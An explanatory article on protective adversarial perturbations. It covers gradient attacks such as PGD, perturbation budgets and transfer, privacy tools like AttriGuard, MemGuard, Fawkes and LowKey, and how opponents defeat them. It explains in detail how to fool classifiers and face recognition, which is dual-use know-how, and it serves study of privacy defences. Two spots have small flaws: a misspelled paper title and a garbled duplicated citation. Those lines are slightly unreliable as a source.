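# Adversarial examples used to protect data: how protective perturbations work and where they fail

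## What is a protective perturbation?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. For example, changing the brightness of each pixel in a photograph of a dog by a few levels can make an image classifier (a model that assigns pictures to categories) label it as something else, even though people still see the same dog. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013, and most researchers since have treated it as a security problem in which the maker of the adversarial example is the attacker and the owner of the model is the victim.

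A protective perturbation is the same kind of change, made to benefit the data's owner. Someone alters a portrait, a painting or a recording before releasing it, so that a model cannot recognise the face, learn from the picture or imitate the style. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods for images, describes this as a reversal of roles, in which the person whom the model would harm makes the adversarial example and the model's operator tries to get round it. Papers differ on which of the two they call the attacker. Neutral terms are *protector*, for whoever alters the data before release, and *opponent*, for whoever wants to use the data against the protector's wishes.

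The same reversal can be applied to data other than images. Jia and Gong (2019) observe in *Defending against Machine Learning based Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* that an opponent who relies on a classifier inherits its weaknesses. In their main case, the opponent uses a person's ratings of phone apps to guess which city that person lives in, and the protector alters a few ratings to make the guess wrong.

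### How a gradient finds the change

A classifier turns an image into a score for each possible label. During training, a loss function measures how far the scores are from the correct answer, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how the loss would change if each of the model's internal weights rose slightly. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Backpropagation can also calculate how the loss would change if the weights stayed fixed and each pixel value rose slightly. The result is a list of numbers, one per pixel value, called the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign of each number shows whether raising or lowering that pixel value would make the model more wrong.

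The simplest method takes one step in that direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named it the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, takes many smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^t} L(f(x^{t}), y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, $f$ the model, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_{x^t} L$ gives the direction, and the sign function keeps only "up" or "down" for each pixel value. The step size $\alpha$ fixes how far each value moves. The symbol $\Pi$ stands for the projection: wherever a value has drifted further than $\varepsilon$ from the original, the method pulls it back to the limit. Then it computes a new gradient and repeats. (The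 formula climbs the loss, so it is strictly an ascent. The usual name comes from treating it as descent on the negative of the loss.)

This procedure may not find the worst possible change, because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar values of the loss, so they conjectured that no other method using only gradients would do much better. They wanted to train models that resist such changes, but people protecting data use the same procedure to create changes that disrupt models.

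### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. Put them on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that the weights have an average absolute size of 0.01. Now move every value by 8/255, about 0.03, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every one of these changes pushes the score the same way, so the total shift is

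$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 47.$$

Each pixel value contributes about 0.0003 to the shift in the score. The shift is large because the image has so many values. On a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels, the same change would shift the score by only about 1.

Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing, because the effects of its individual changes mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the typical shift is about 0.12, about 390 times smaller than 47. Adding random grain to a photograph therefore does not protect it, even though a protective perturbation may look like faint grain.

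Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on altered ones, although the change was a quarter of the full brightness range, which people can see while still reading the digits easily. The explanation fits deep networks less well because they are not linear. It assumes that a network behaves almost linearly in a small region around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found more non-linearity along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. The sum therefore helps explain why many small changes can matter, but it does not fully explain why a particular network fails.

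A more recent hypothesis attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its internal representation has dimensions to keep apart. Concepts that share dimensions interfere slightly with one another. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that a perturbation can slightly activate many interfering concepts, whose combined effect overwhelms the concept that matters. Small effects add up as in the linear explanation, but inside the network rather than at its input. In small artificial networks, they could raise or lower superposition, and vulnerability rose and fell with it. In ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, and found signs of less superposition in versions trained to resist adversarial examples. *Why Does Robustness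 Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question, though PGD works whichever explanation is right.

### The perturbation budget

The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, limits how much the protector may change the data. The most common kind caps the change to each pixel value. With a budget of 8/255, each value can change by at most 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale of an ordinary digital image. A larger budget gives the protector more room to mislead a model but makes the change easier to see.

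A per-pixel cap is easy to compute, but it models human vision poorly because it treats each pixel as independent of its neighbours. Some protectors instead use a perceptual distance. The best known is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. LPIPS feeds two images through a trained image network, records the activity in several layers, scales each channel by a learned weight and adds up the squared differences, averaged over the picture. The team collected 484,000 human judgments, most of them from people who saw a small patch with two distorted copies and chose the copy closer to the original. On such choices, people scored 73.9% for agreement with one another. Distances from three trained networks agreed with people 67% to 69% of the time before the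 team tuned them on the judgments, compared with 63.2% for plain per-pixel distance.

Random guessing would be right half the time, so the gain is real but moderate. The distortions were also everyday ones, such as blur, noise and compression, and the patches measured 64 by 64 pixels. A low LPIPS value is some evidence that strangers will not notice a change, but weaker evidence that a painter will accept it in a finished work.

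### Access, surrogates and transfer

The protector needs a model to compute a gradient. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes three levels of knowledge about a model in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). With white-box access, a person knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. With black-box access, the person knows little or nothing about it and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access covers the cases in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights.

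Someone posting a holiday photograph has black-box access at best, and often the opponent's model does not exist yet. The protector therefore computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model that stands in for the unknown one, and relies on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made on one model to work on another. An early demonstration was striking. *Transferability in Machine Learning* reported in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016)

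 misclassification rates of 96.19% for a commercial classifier from Amazon and 88.94% for one from Google. The surrogates in those tests, however, had learned from 800 queries to the very service they imitated, which a protector can rarely arrange.

Without such help, transfer varies widely. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on the same 1,000 photographs, with a budget of 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The figures show the percentage of altered images that each model misclassified. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like the surrogate, while ViT and Swin are transformers, which have a different design.

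| Method | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| GRA, a method built for transfer | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 | 70.9 |

Going from one step to ten doubles the success rate on the surrogate but lowers it on every other model in the table, probably because the extra steps fit the perturbation to peculiarities of ResNet-50. Better methods recover much of that drop, but even GRA fails on more than half of the images against ViT.

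Newer models that match pictures with text show a similar pattern. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), perturbations made on one version of the model CLIP succeeded about 84% of the time on another version of CLIP, but only 32% to 50% of the time on ALBEF, a model from a different family. Transfer was also asymmetric, so perturbations may transfer well from one model to another but poorly in reverse. A protector therefore can't tell much from a success rate near 100% on the surrogate about how well the perturbation will work against an unknown opponent's model.

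### Evasion and poisoning

A perturbation can affect a model after training or during it. Evasion alters an input to a trained model so that the model errs on that input. For example, a spammer can pad an advertisement with harmless words to get it past a mail filter, without changing the filter itself. Poisoning alters the data from which a model will learn, so that the trained model errs later. If the filter learns from its users' reports, the spammer could open many accounts and mark junk mail as legitimate. The next version of the filter would then let more junk through, including messages the spammer never touched.

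A protective perturbation can work by evasion, such as making an existing face-recognition system fail to match a portrait, or by poisoning, which spoils a model trained on the altered pictures. Poisoning perturbations are harder to compute because their effect has to survive a training run that the opponent controls. The opponent may also mix the altered pictures with clean ones from elsewhere.

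### Embeddings and image generators

Many of the models that people want to protect their data from do not choose from a fixed list of labels. A face-recognition system has to work on people who were not in its training data, so it converts each face into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that photographs of the same person give similar lists. The system decides whether two photographs match by measuring how close their embeddings are, often by the angle between them. *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (2025) uses embeddings from the face model ArcFace in this way to measure whether a generated face still resembles the real person.

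The protector can use the machinery of PGD here with a different goal. Instead of raising a classifier's loss, the protector moves the embedding of the photograph towards that of a decoy, such as another person's face:

$$\min_{\delta} \lVert E(x+\delta) - E(x_{\text{decoy}}) \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $E$ is the model that computes embeddings, $\delta$ is the perturbation, and the condition on the right limits how much $\delta$ can change each pixel value. Fawkes, a tool that alters portraits, uses decoys of this kind.

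Imitating an artist usually involves fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of data, such as one artist's pictures. The existing model is often a latent diffusion model, an image generator that includes an encoder, a denoiser and a decoder. The encoder compresses a picture into a much smaller array of numbers, called the latent. The denoiser learns to predict the random noise mixed into latents. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser many times, guided by a text prompt. The decoder then turns the resulting latent into pixels.

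The protector can target either the encoder or the denoiser. A perturbation aimed at the encoder makes one picture's latent resemble that of a different picture, so the denoiser trains on misleading data. Glaze, a tool for artists, disguises a style in a similar way. A perturbation aimed at the denoiser makes the noise harder to predict or disrupts the fine-tuning itself. *RAPID* (2026) notes that perturbations aimed at the encoder are more stable to compute, because the path from pixels to latent is fixed and the protector doesn't need to simulate the opponent's training. But they depend on that particular encoder, so if the opponent's generator compresses pictures differently, the protector must rely on the perturbation transferring to it.

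### What a protection must do

A protection has to meet three conditions at once. The altered data must look (or sound) unchanged to people, it must mislead the opponent's model, and it must go on doing so after whatever the opponent tries. The survey by Zhang and colleagues puts them into two expressions:

$$d(x, \tilde{x}) \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad F(g(\tilde{x})) \ne y$$

The first expression keeps the distance $d$ between the original image $x$ and the released version $\tilde{x}$ within the budget. In the second, $F$ is the opponent's system, $y$ is the output it is meant to produce, and $g$ is anything that happens to the image before it reaches $F$, such as a social network's routine compression or a deliberate attempt to remove the perturbation. The protector wants the second expression to hold for every $g$ that leaves the image useful, and does not know in advance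 which one the opponent will choose.

The conditions conflict because a stronger perturbation is harder to remove but easier to see. The last condition is especially hard to meet because the protector releases the file once and cannot revise the copies that others have taken, while the opponent can try one method after another and wait for better tools. Some of those tools need no knowledge of the protection. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) reports that ordinary image-to-image generators, used as general noise removers, threaten existing schemes.

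Zhang and colleagues expect protective perturbations to stay useful as long as developers train models by gradients, because every such model so far has been vulnerable to adversarial examples. That is reasonable for unreleased pictures, because a protector can compute a new perturbation against the models in use at the time, but pictures already in circulation keep the perturbation they were released with.

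## How did an attack on classifiers become a way to protect data?

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers began using adversarial examples to protect privacy, first in photographs, then in app ratings, and then in a model's own outputs. Within a year, other researchers defeated the protection for model outputs with a method its designers had not guarded against.

### Photo privacy as a game

*Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection* (Oh, Fritz and Schiele, 2017) considered people who share photos on social media but do not want software to identify them. Blurring a face spoils the picture, and earlier studies had found that recognition often works anyway. Adversarial perturbations looked more promising, but simple processing, such as a slight blur, could undo much of their effect. The protector does not know which processing the opponent will use, so the paper treated the problem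 as a game between them.

The protector chooses a way to perturb the photo, and the opponent chooses a way to process it before passing it to a recognition model. Each knows the other's options but not the other's choice. The opponent's payoff is the share of photos in which the model identifies the person correctly. The protector's payoff is the remaining share, so whatever one player gains, the other loses.

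They measured the payoffs on 4,820 head shots of 366 people from the photo site Flickr. The image network GoogLeNet recognised 87.8% of the unaltered pictures. The team's own perturbation, GAMAN, cut this to zero when the model received the perturbed values directly. Resizing the picture and rounding its pixel values, which are necessary to save it as a file, raised the rate to 4.0%, and adding a blur raised it to 22.2%. With an older method, DeepFool, the rate rose from zero to 51.8% after resizing and rounding alone, because DeepFool stops altering the picture as soon as the model errs. GAMAN continues past that point, so its perturbation can withstand more damage from later processing.

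The protector can also prepare for processing, such as blur, by computing the gradient through it, so that the perturbation misleads the model on the processed picture. The table shows the recognition rates, in percent, for three of the protector's six options against all six of the opponent's. In the last column, the opponent averages the model's scores over the four kinds of processing and the unprocessed picture.

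| Perturbation prepared for | Resizing and rounding only | Shift | Noise | Blur | Crop | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | 6.6 | 15.0 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 9.9 |
| Blur | 0.4 | 0.8 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| All four | 0.7 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

A protector who has to settle on one option should prepare for blur, because the worst result in that row is 8.6%. Choosing at random does slightly better. The protector looks for the probabilities that make the opponent's best reply as weak as possible:

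$$\min_{\theta^u}\ \max_{\theta^r}\ \sum_{i,j}\theta^u_i\,\theta^r_j\,p_{ij}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the recognition rate when the protector uses option $i$ and the opponent option $j$, and $\theta^u$ and $\theta^r$ are the probabilities with which they use them. In the solution, the protector prepares for blur 61% of the time and for all four kinds of processing 39% of the time. If the opponent uses noise, the average recognition rate is $0.61 \times 8.6 + 0.39 \times 5.2 \approx 7.3$%. Blur gives about 7.2%, and the opponent's other options give lower rates. The opponent therefore recognises at most about 7.3% of the photos, whichever option on the list they choose.

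That bound holds only if the list is complete, both players use the same known model, and the opponent does not retrain it on perturbed photos. In an example from Oh and colleagues, a protector who had not thought of noise would expect a rate of at most 5.8% and get 8.6%. The gap is small there only because noise is a weak countermeasure. They acknowledge that their framework can do little about unknown methods except add them once they appear. By then the photo may have been online for years, a problem that became central with Fawkes.

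The same team also made selective perturbations, which block one recogniser and leave another working. In one test, GoogLeNet recognised only 8.7% of the photos, while the share recognised by a second network, AlexNet, rose from 83.8% to 97.9%. In principle, a user could let a trusted photo service sort an album that a stranger's software could not search, if whoever makes the perturbations has both models.

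### AttriGuard

A game with six options on each side is easy to solve, but most personal data can change in far too many ways to list. Jia and Gong (2018), in *AttriGuard*, worked with ratings of 10,000 phone apps, from which an opponent guesses the user's city. The cost of solving the corresponding game exactly grows exponentially with the number of apps. AttriGuard gives up the guarantee that an exact solution would provide but keeps the random choice. (Jia and Gong describe it as the first use of evasion for privacy protection, though Oh and colleagues had done the same with photos a year earlier.)

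The protector here is a program on the user's device, such as a browser extension. It has no access to the opponent's classifier, so it trains a surrogate classifier on data from people who have made their city public. The designers also kept the user's real city out of the program, so that anyone who broke in would not find it there.

In its first step, AttriGuard looks for the smallest change that would make the surrogate $C$ name each possible city $i$:

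$$r_i = \arg\min_{r} \lVert r \rVert_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x + r) = i$$

Here $x$ is the list of ratings and $\lVert r \rVert_0$ is the number of ratings that the change $r$ affects. The program computes how the surrogate's confidence in city $i$ would change with each rating, then raises or lowers the rating expected to increase that confidence the most. It repeats this until the surrogate predicts city $i$. Users can restrict it to editing existing ratings or to adding new ones. With 25 cities, this produces 25 candidate changes, one of which is empty because the surrogate already predicts that city.

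The second step picks one of the candidates at random. Steering everyone towards the same decoy city would take too many changes for some users. AttriGuard instead starts from a target probability $p_i$ for each city, such as its share of all users. It then finds the closest set of probabilities $M_i$ that keeps the average number of changed ratings within a budget. The solution has a simple form:

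$$M_i = \frac{p_i}{\mu \lVert r_i \rVert_0 + \lambda}$$

The constants $\mu$ and $\lambda$ make the average number of changes meet the budget and the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose three cities have equal targets and need 0, 2 and 8 changed ratings, and the budget is 2 changes on average. The formula gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so AttriGuard uses a decoy less often the more changes it needs. In half the cases it changes nothing, and the opponent may well guess right. AttriGuard aims to make the opponent's guesses no better than guesses based on the cities' sizes, so some users still get no protection.

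Jia and Gong tested this on 16,238 users, who had rated 23.2 apps each on average. Without protection, three ordinary classifiers predicted the right city for 39% to 44% of the test users, while always guessing the most common city would have been right for 10%. Changing an average of four ratings per user reduced a neural network's accuracy from 39% to about 10%, even though the surrogate was a much simpler model. Accuracy stayed below 15% when the protector and the opponent trained their models on entirely different users. Transfer worked well in this case, but four changes are a noticeable share of 23 ratings.

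Jia and Gong also tested opponents who adapt. Three used classifiers designed to resist adversarial examples, and a fourth smoothed out ratings that did not fit the broad patterns in the data. The smoothing held up better than most other methods as the number of changes grew, but its accuracy started at only 27% and also fell toward the 10% baseline. Jia and Gong accept that someone may find a better way to detect the changes. Their tests also cover only one release of the data, and an opponent who had seen a user's earlier ratings could learn more.

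### MemGuard and its defeat

The next protection altered a model's answers instead of a person's data. It defended against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the model's training data. Membership alone can reveal a secret. If a hospital trains a model only on cancer patients, for example, an attacker who learns that someone's record was used learns that the person has cancer.

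Many classifiers return a confidence score for every label, and they tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. An opponent can therefore train a second classifier to tell from the scores whether an example was in the training data. In *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019), the protector is now the model's owner, who alters the scores to try to mislead the second classifier.

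MemGuard first trains its own classifier for spotting members. For each query, it looks for the smallest change to the scores that puts this classifier's estimate of membership at 50%. The altered scores must still add up to 1, and the highest must still belong to the same label, so that customers who only want the label get the same result. MemGuard then applies the change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a set limit. It derives this random choice from the query, so that an identical query always gets the same answer. Otherwise an opponent could ask repeatedly, collect both versions of the scores and work out which was genuine.

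Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard on location records, hospital records from Texas and images of tissue. Half of the test records were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Without protection, the standard attacks were right 58% to 81% of the time. On the location records, MemGuard brought every attack they tried down to 50% once the distortion averaged about 0.8, which is equivalent to moving 40 percentage points of confidence from some labels to others. Those attacks included one adapted by training on altered scores and another adapted by rounding the scores to one decimal place.

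Keeping the label intact left an opening. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, point out that an opponent can ignore the scores and guess "member" whenever the model's label is correct. If half of the tested records are members, the accuracy of this "gap attack" depends only on how often the model is right on its training data and on new data:

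$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{train}} - \text{acc}_{\text{test}}}{2}$$

The MemGuard team's own model of the Texas records was right on 99.98% of its training data and 51.59% of new data. For these figures, the formula gives an attack accuracy of 74.2%. In 2020, *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* re-tested MemGuard with other attacks and reported the same accuracy on these records. The original tests had found 50.3%.

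An opponent can do better than the gap attack by querying the model with altered copies of a record. Training examples tend to be further than other records from the boundary where the model's label changes, so changing their labels takes more noise. The opponent can add random noise many times and count how often the label stays the same, or search for the smallest change that flips it. This search produces an adversarial example, so the technique behind MemGuard also helps to defeat it. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of attacks that Choquette-Choo and colleagues ran on four datasets.

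| Data | Scores, no protection | Scores, with MemGuard | Labels under noise, with or without MemGuard | Gap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital records | 84.0 | 50.0 | 80.3 | 73.9 |
| Purchases | 86.1 | 50.0 | 87.4 | 67.1 |
| Locations | 92.6 | 50.0 | 89.2 | 72.1 |
| Adult | 59.9 | 50.0 | 58.7 | 58.7 |

The second column should have been a warning. The scores include the label, so an opponent who has the scores can always use the gap attack. An accuracy of 50%, when the gap attack would get 74%, means that the tester used a poor attack and the information is still there. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trace the mistake to attacks that the testers had tuned on models without MemGuard. Researchers had made similar mistakes when testing defences of classifiers against adversarial examples, and would make them again when testing later protections for images.

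It is less certain how much this matters for privacy. The models in these tests had memorised small datasets, which makes members easy to spot, and the attack that adds noise used 10,000 queries per record. *OSLO* (2024) notes that such label-only attacks tend to find few members when false alarms are kept rare. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, conclude that membership inference attacks are generally a weak threat under realistic conditions. MemGuard may therefore be less necessary, but it still does not give the protection it was supposed to. In the tests by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, only two measures consistently reduced the leak: strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, and differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the model. Both made the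 model less accurate.

### The general argument

Jia and Gong had observed that opponents who rely on classifiers inherit their weaknesses, and in a 2019 chapter they extended this observation to many other kinds of inference. Opponents use machine learning to identify the author of an anonymous text, to tell from encrypted traffic which website someone is visiting, and to work out a phone's location from its motion sensors. In each case, the protector could alter what the classifier receives. Jia and Gong also suggested poisoning, in which a social network could add fake users with misleading profiles so that anyone who trains on its data learns the wrong patterns.

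The main alternative was to add random noise under differential privacy, which gives a mathematical guarantee whatever method the opponent uses. Jia and Gong consider this guarantee stronger than the task requires, and therefore wasteful. In the AttriGuard tests, such a method had to change the data much more to bring the opponent's accuracy down to the same level. An adversarial perturbation can be smaller because it targets a particular weakness, but it may leave the private information in the data. With MemGuard, for example, an opponent could still find that information just by looking at a part of the answer that the protector had promised not to change.

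Jia and Gong expect an arms race in which an opponent could respond by, for example, detecting the added noise, removing the fake users or switching to a more robust classifier. They speculate that a large enough change will always mislead even a robust classifier. Even if they are right, larger changes make the data less useful. They also say that the approach depends on transfer, which the protector can improve by using several surrogates or, again, by making larger changes.

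### Protective optimization technologies

Around the same time, other researchers asked who should be allowed to resist an automated system. Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, criticise research on algorithmic fairness for relying on companies to correct their own systems. A company may have no reason to do so, and even a system that treats all its users equally can harm people who never use it. The paper proposes "protective optimization technologies", tools that let the people affected change a system's inputs without the company's cooperation.

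The category is much wider than adversarial examples. It includes printed glasses that mislead face recognition, but also the browser tool AdNauseam, which clicks on every advertisement to make the user's profile worthless, and Uber drivers who switch off their apps together to push up fares. Kulynych and colleagues describe the common structure, which poisoning shares, as one optimisation inside another. The company adjusts its system to serve its own goal, given the data it receives, and the protector looks for the easiest change to those data that makes the adjusted system less harmful.

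They worked out two cases. The navigation app Waze had been sending drivers through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, whenever the nearby highway was slow. In their model, Waze starts rerouting drivers when highway traffic slows to about 31 miles per hour. If the town could make selected streets up to 75% slower to cross, for example with speed bumps, the rerouting would not start until traffic slowed to 19 miles per hour. The second case is a simulated bank that learns from 800 German loan applications and wrongly refuses some people with little money in their accounts. Volunteers take out and repay carefully chosen loans so that the bank's retrained model rates similar applicants more highly. Ten such loans removed nine wrongful refusals, or seven when other new loans arrived at the same time. The calculation assumes the volunteers can see the bank's training data and test retrained models,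 which real borrowers could hardly do.

Both interventions move some of the harm elsewhere. Drivers who avoid Leonia probably go through another town, and the bank also grants more loans to people who cannot repay them. Kulynych and colleagues accept this because they consider it legitimate to shift harm to where it does less damage. They also see value in provoking a company into countermeasures, because its reaction exposes the power it wants to keep. On that view, a protection may achieve something even if an opponent eventually defeats it, but that does little for someone who only wanted to keep a photograph private.

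Their main worry is the arms race that Jia and Gong also expect. The side with the most knowledge and resources will probably have the most effective tools, which leaves the people who most need protection in the weakest position. Companies that track people continuously through many channels are even harder to mislead, because a protector would have to build a convincing false profile of the person across all of those channels.

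## Can altered photographs keep a person out of face recognition?

The start-up Clearview AI built a face-recognition service by collecting more than three billion photographs from the web without asking the people in them. Two research teams responded with Fawkes (2020) and LowKey (2021), tools that alter a portrait before its owner posts it. Both did well in their makers' tests, even against commercial services. Later in 2021, another team got past both tools and argued that no tool of this kind can give lasting protection, because the protector has to act first.

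Both tools aim to stop an opponent from recognising a person in other pictures that the protector can't alter, such as a frame from a security camera or a stalker's snapshot. They don't try to hide who is in the altered photo, because it usually comes from a profile with a name on it, so the opponent already knows. Instead, the altered photos have to mislead the opponent so badly about the person's face that ordinary photos of it no longer match. Oh and colleagues set an easier task in 2017, in which the protector could alter the picture where the recogniser had to identify the person.

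### Fawkes

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, call their perturbation a cloak. Ideally, it would change the photo's embedding as much as the budget allows:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\left(\Phi(x),\ \Phi(x+\delta)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta| < \rho$$

Here $x$ is the user's photo, $\delta$ the cloak, $\Phi$ the surrogate model that computes embeddings, and $\rho$ the budget. Searching for the largest possible change is slow, so Fawkes instead moves the embedding towards that of a decoy's photo, $x_T$:

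$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\left(\Phi(x_T),\ \Phi(x+\delta)\right) + \lambda \max\left(|\delta| - \rho,\ 0\right)$$

The second term penalises the cloak once it exceeds the budget, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Aiming at a real face also avoids extreme embeddings, which an opponent could detect as anomalies.

To choose the decoy, Fawkes takes a random set of people from a public collection of photos and computes each person's average embedding, $C_k$. It then picks the person whose average is furthest from the closest of the user's own photos, $X_U$:

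$$T = \arg\max_{k}\ \min_{x \in X_U} \mathrm{Dist}\left(\Phi(x),\ C_k\right)$$

In the Fawkes paper's example, cloaking shifts the features of the actress Gwyneth Paltrow's photos towards those of a decoy, the actor Patrick Dempsey. Fawkes pairs each photo with a randomly chosen photo of the decoy, so the cloaks vary and are harder to detect and remove.

A model trained on the cloaked photos associates the user's name with a region of embedding space near the decoy. An uncloaked photo still maps to the user's original region, where the closest name now belongs to someone else. The decoy doesn't have to be someone the opponent tracks, but cloaks work reliably only if the opponent's model includes enough other people. Cloaks protected the user 68% of the time when the model included two people, and more than 99% of the time when it included more than six.

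Fawkes limits how much it alters a photo to a DSSIM of 0.007, where DSSIM is an index of how much the local structure of two images differs. When the protector and the opponent computed embeddings with the same model, any limit above 0.005 made the opponent misidentify the user every time. Cloaks worked less well when the two models differed, so the team first trained the protector's model to resist small perturbations, because a change that shifts a resistant model's embeddings tends to shift other models' embeddings too. Protection was then between 95% and 100% for every pair of models they tried.

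The researchers tested the commercial services with 82 photos of one co-author, uploading 50 cloaked photos and keeping 32 unaltered ones as test photos. Cloaks made with an ordinary surrogate model protected all the test photos against Microsoft's Azure, 34% against Amazon's Rekognition and none against the Chinese service Face++. Cloaks made with a resistant surrogate protected all of them against all three services. This result is impressive, but it covers only one person.

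The team reported that protection fell below 39% if more than 15% of the user's photos online were unaltered. To counter this, they suggested a second account filled with someone else's photos, which Fawkes had altered to resemble the user in embedding space, so that the opponent would find the user's real features under two names. With this account, protection stayed above 87% as long as the opponent had unaltered copies of fewer than 31% of the user's photos, but only if the protector knew which model the opponent used.

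Blurring the photos, adding noise or compressing them did little to help the opponent. A model trained much more heavily against perturbations cut protection to 64%. A stronger cloak could restore protection to 100%, but the user would have to know to apply one before posting. Shan and colleagues acknowledged that a later workaround could expose photos already cloaked with Fawkes, and said they were "under no illusion" that Fawkes was future-proof.

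Strong cloaks were also easy to see. *This tool could protect your photos from facial recognition* (Hill, 2020) describes family photos that the team had altered as strongly as possible. The reporter looked "ghoulish", a three-year-old seemed to have facial hair, and the reporter's husband appeared to have a black eye. One cause was the use of the most dissimilar face as a decoy, since that face usually belongs to someone of the opposite sex.

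### LowKey

Large face-recognition systems often compare the embedding of a new photo (the probe) with those of a gallery of photos of known people, without training on the people they track. LowKey, by Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), targets these systems by altering the photos that end up in the gallery. The probe then has no close match under the right name.

LowKey uses no decoy. Apart from scaling factors, it maximises

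$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \lVert f_i(A(x)) - f_i(A(x')) \rVert_2^2 + \lVert f_i(A(x)) - f_i(A(G(x'))) \rVert_2^2 \right) - \alpha\, \mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x')$$

where $x'$ is the altered photo and $f_1$ to $f_n$ are four surrogate models, with two architectures and two training methods between them. The function $A$ finds the face, crops it and aligns it to a standard position, as commercial systems do, so LowKey computes its gradient through those steps. $G$ is a blur, which prepares the perturbation for opponents who smooth the photos. In one test, such opponents recognised 13% to 23% of the probes when the designers had left the blur out of the objective, and at most 1% when they had included it.

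The last term subtracts the perceptual distance LPIPS instead of imposing a fixed limit on the perturbation, and $\alpha$ sets how much visible change is accepted for a given amount of protection.

Cherepanova and colleagues tested LowKey on FaceScrub, a collection of photos of 530 public figures. They altered the gallery photos of 100 of these people and searched for them with unaltered probes. In the test of Amazon's service, the gallery also held a million photos of strangers. The table shows the percentage of searches in which each service found the right person as the closest match or among the 50 closest.

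| Gallery photos | Amazon, closest match | Amazon, closest 50 | Microsoft, closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7 | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 77.5 | 94.9 | 74.2 |
| LowKey | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

The Fawkes figures are far worse than the 100% protection its own team had reported against the same two companies' services. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier test, which used a gallery of only 50 images and counted only the top match. Police often work from a list of candidates, and Fawkes made almost no difference when the list had 50 candidates.

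Even with LowKey at its strongest setting, Amazon still found the right person among the 50 closest matches in 32.5% of searches on full-size photos of ten people. This fell to 11% when the gallery held only five photos of each person. Making the perturbation slightly less visible raised Amazon's success rate in the main test from 2.4% to 17.2%. The team also warned that "specially engineered robust systems" might circumvent the tool.

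### The order of moves

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that tests like these don't account for time. It describes the usual test as a static game in which each side moves once. The protector takes labelled photos $(X, Y)$ and releases altered versions $\tilde{X}$. The opponent trains a model $f$ on $(\tilde{X}, Y)$, and $f$ then receives a new, unaltered photo $x$ of a person $y$. The protector wins if $f(x) \neq y$ and the altered photos still look close enough to the originals.

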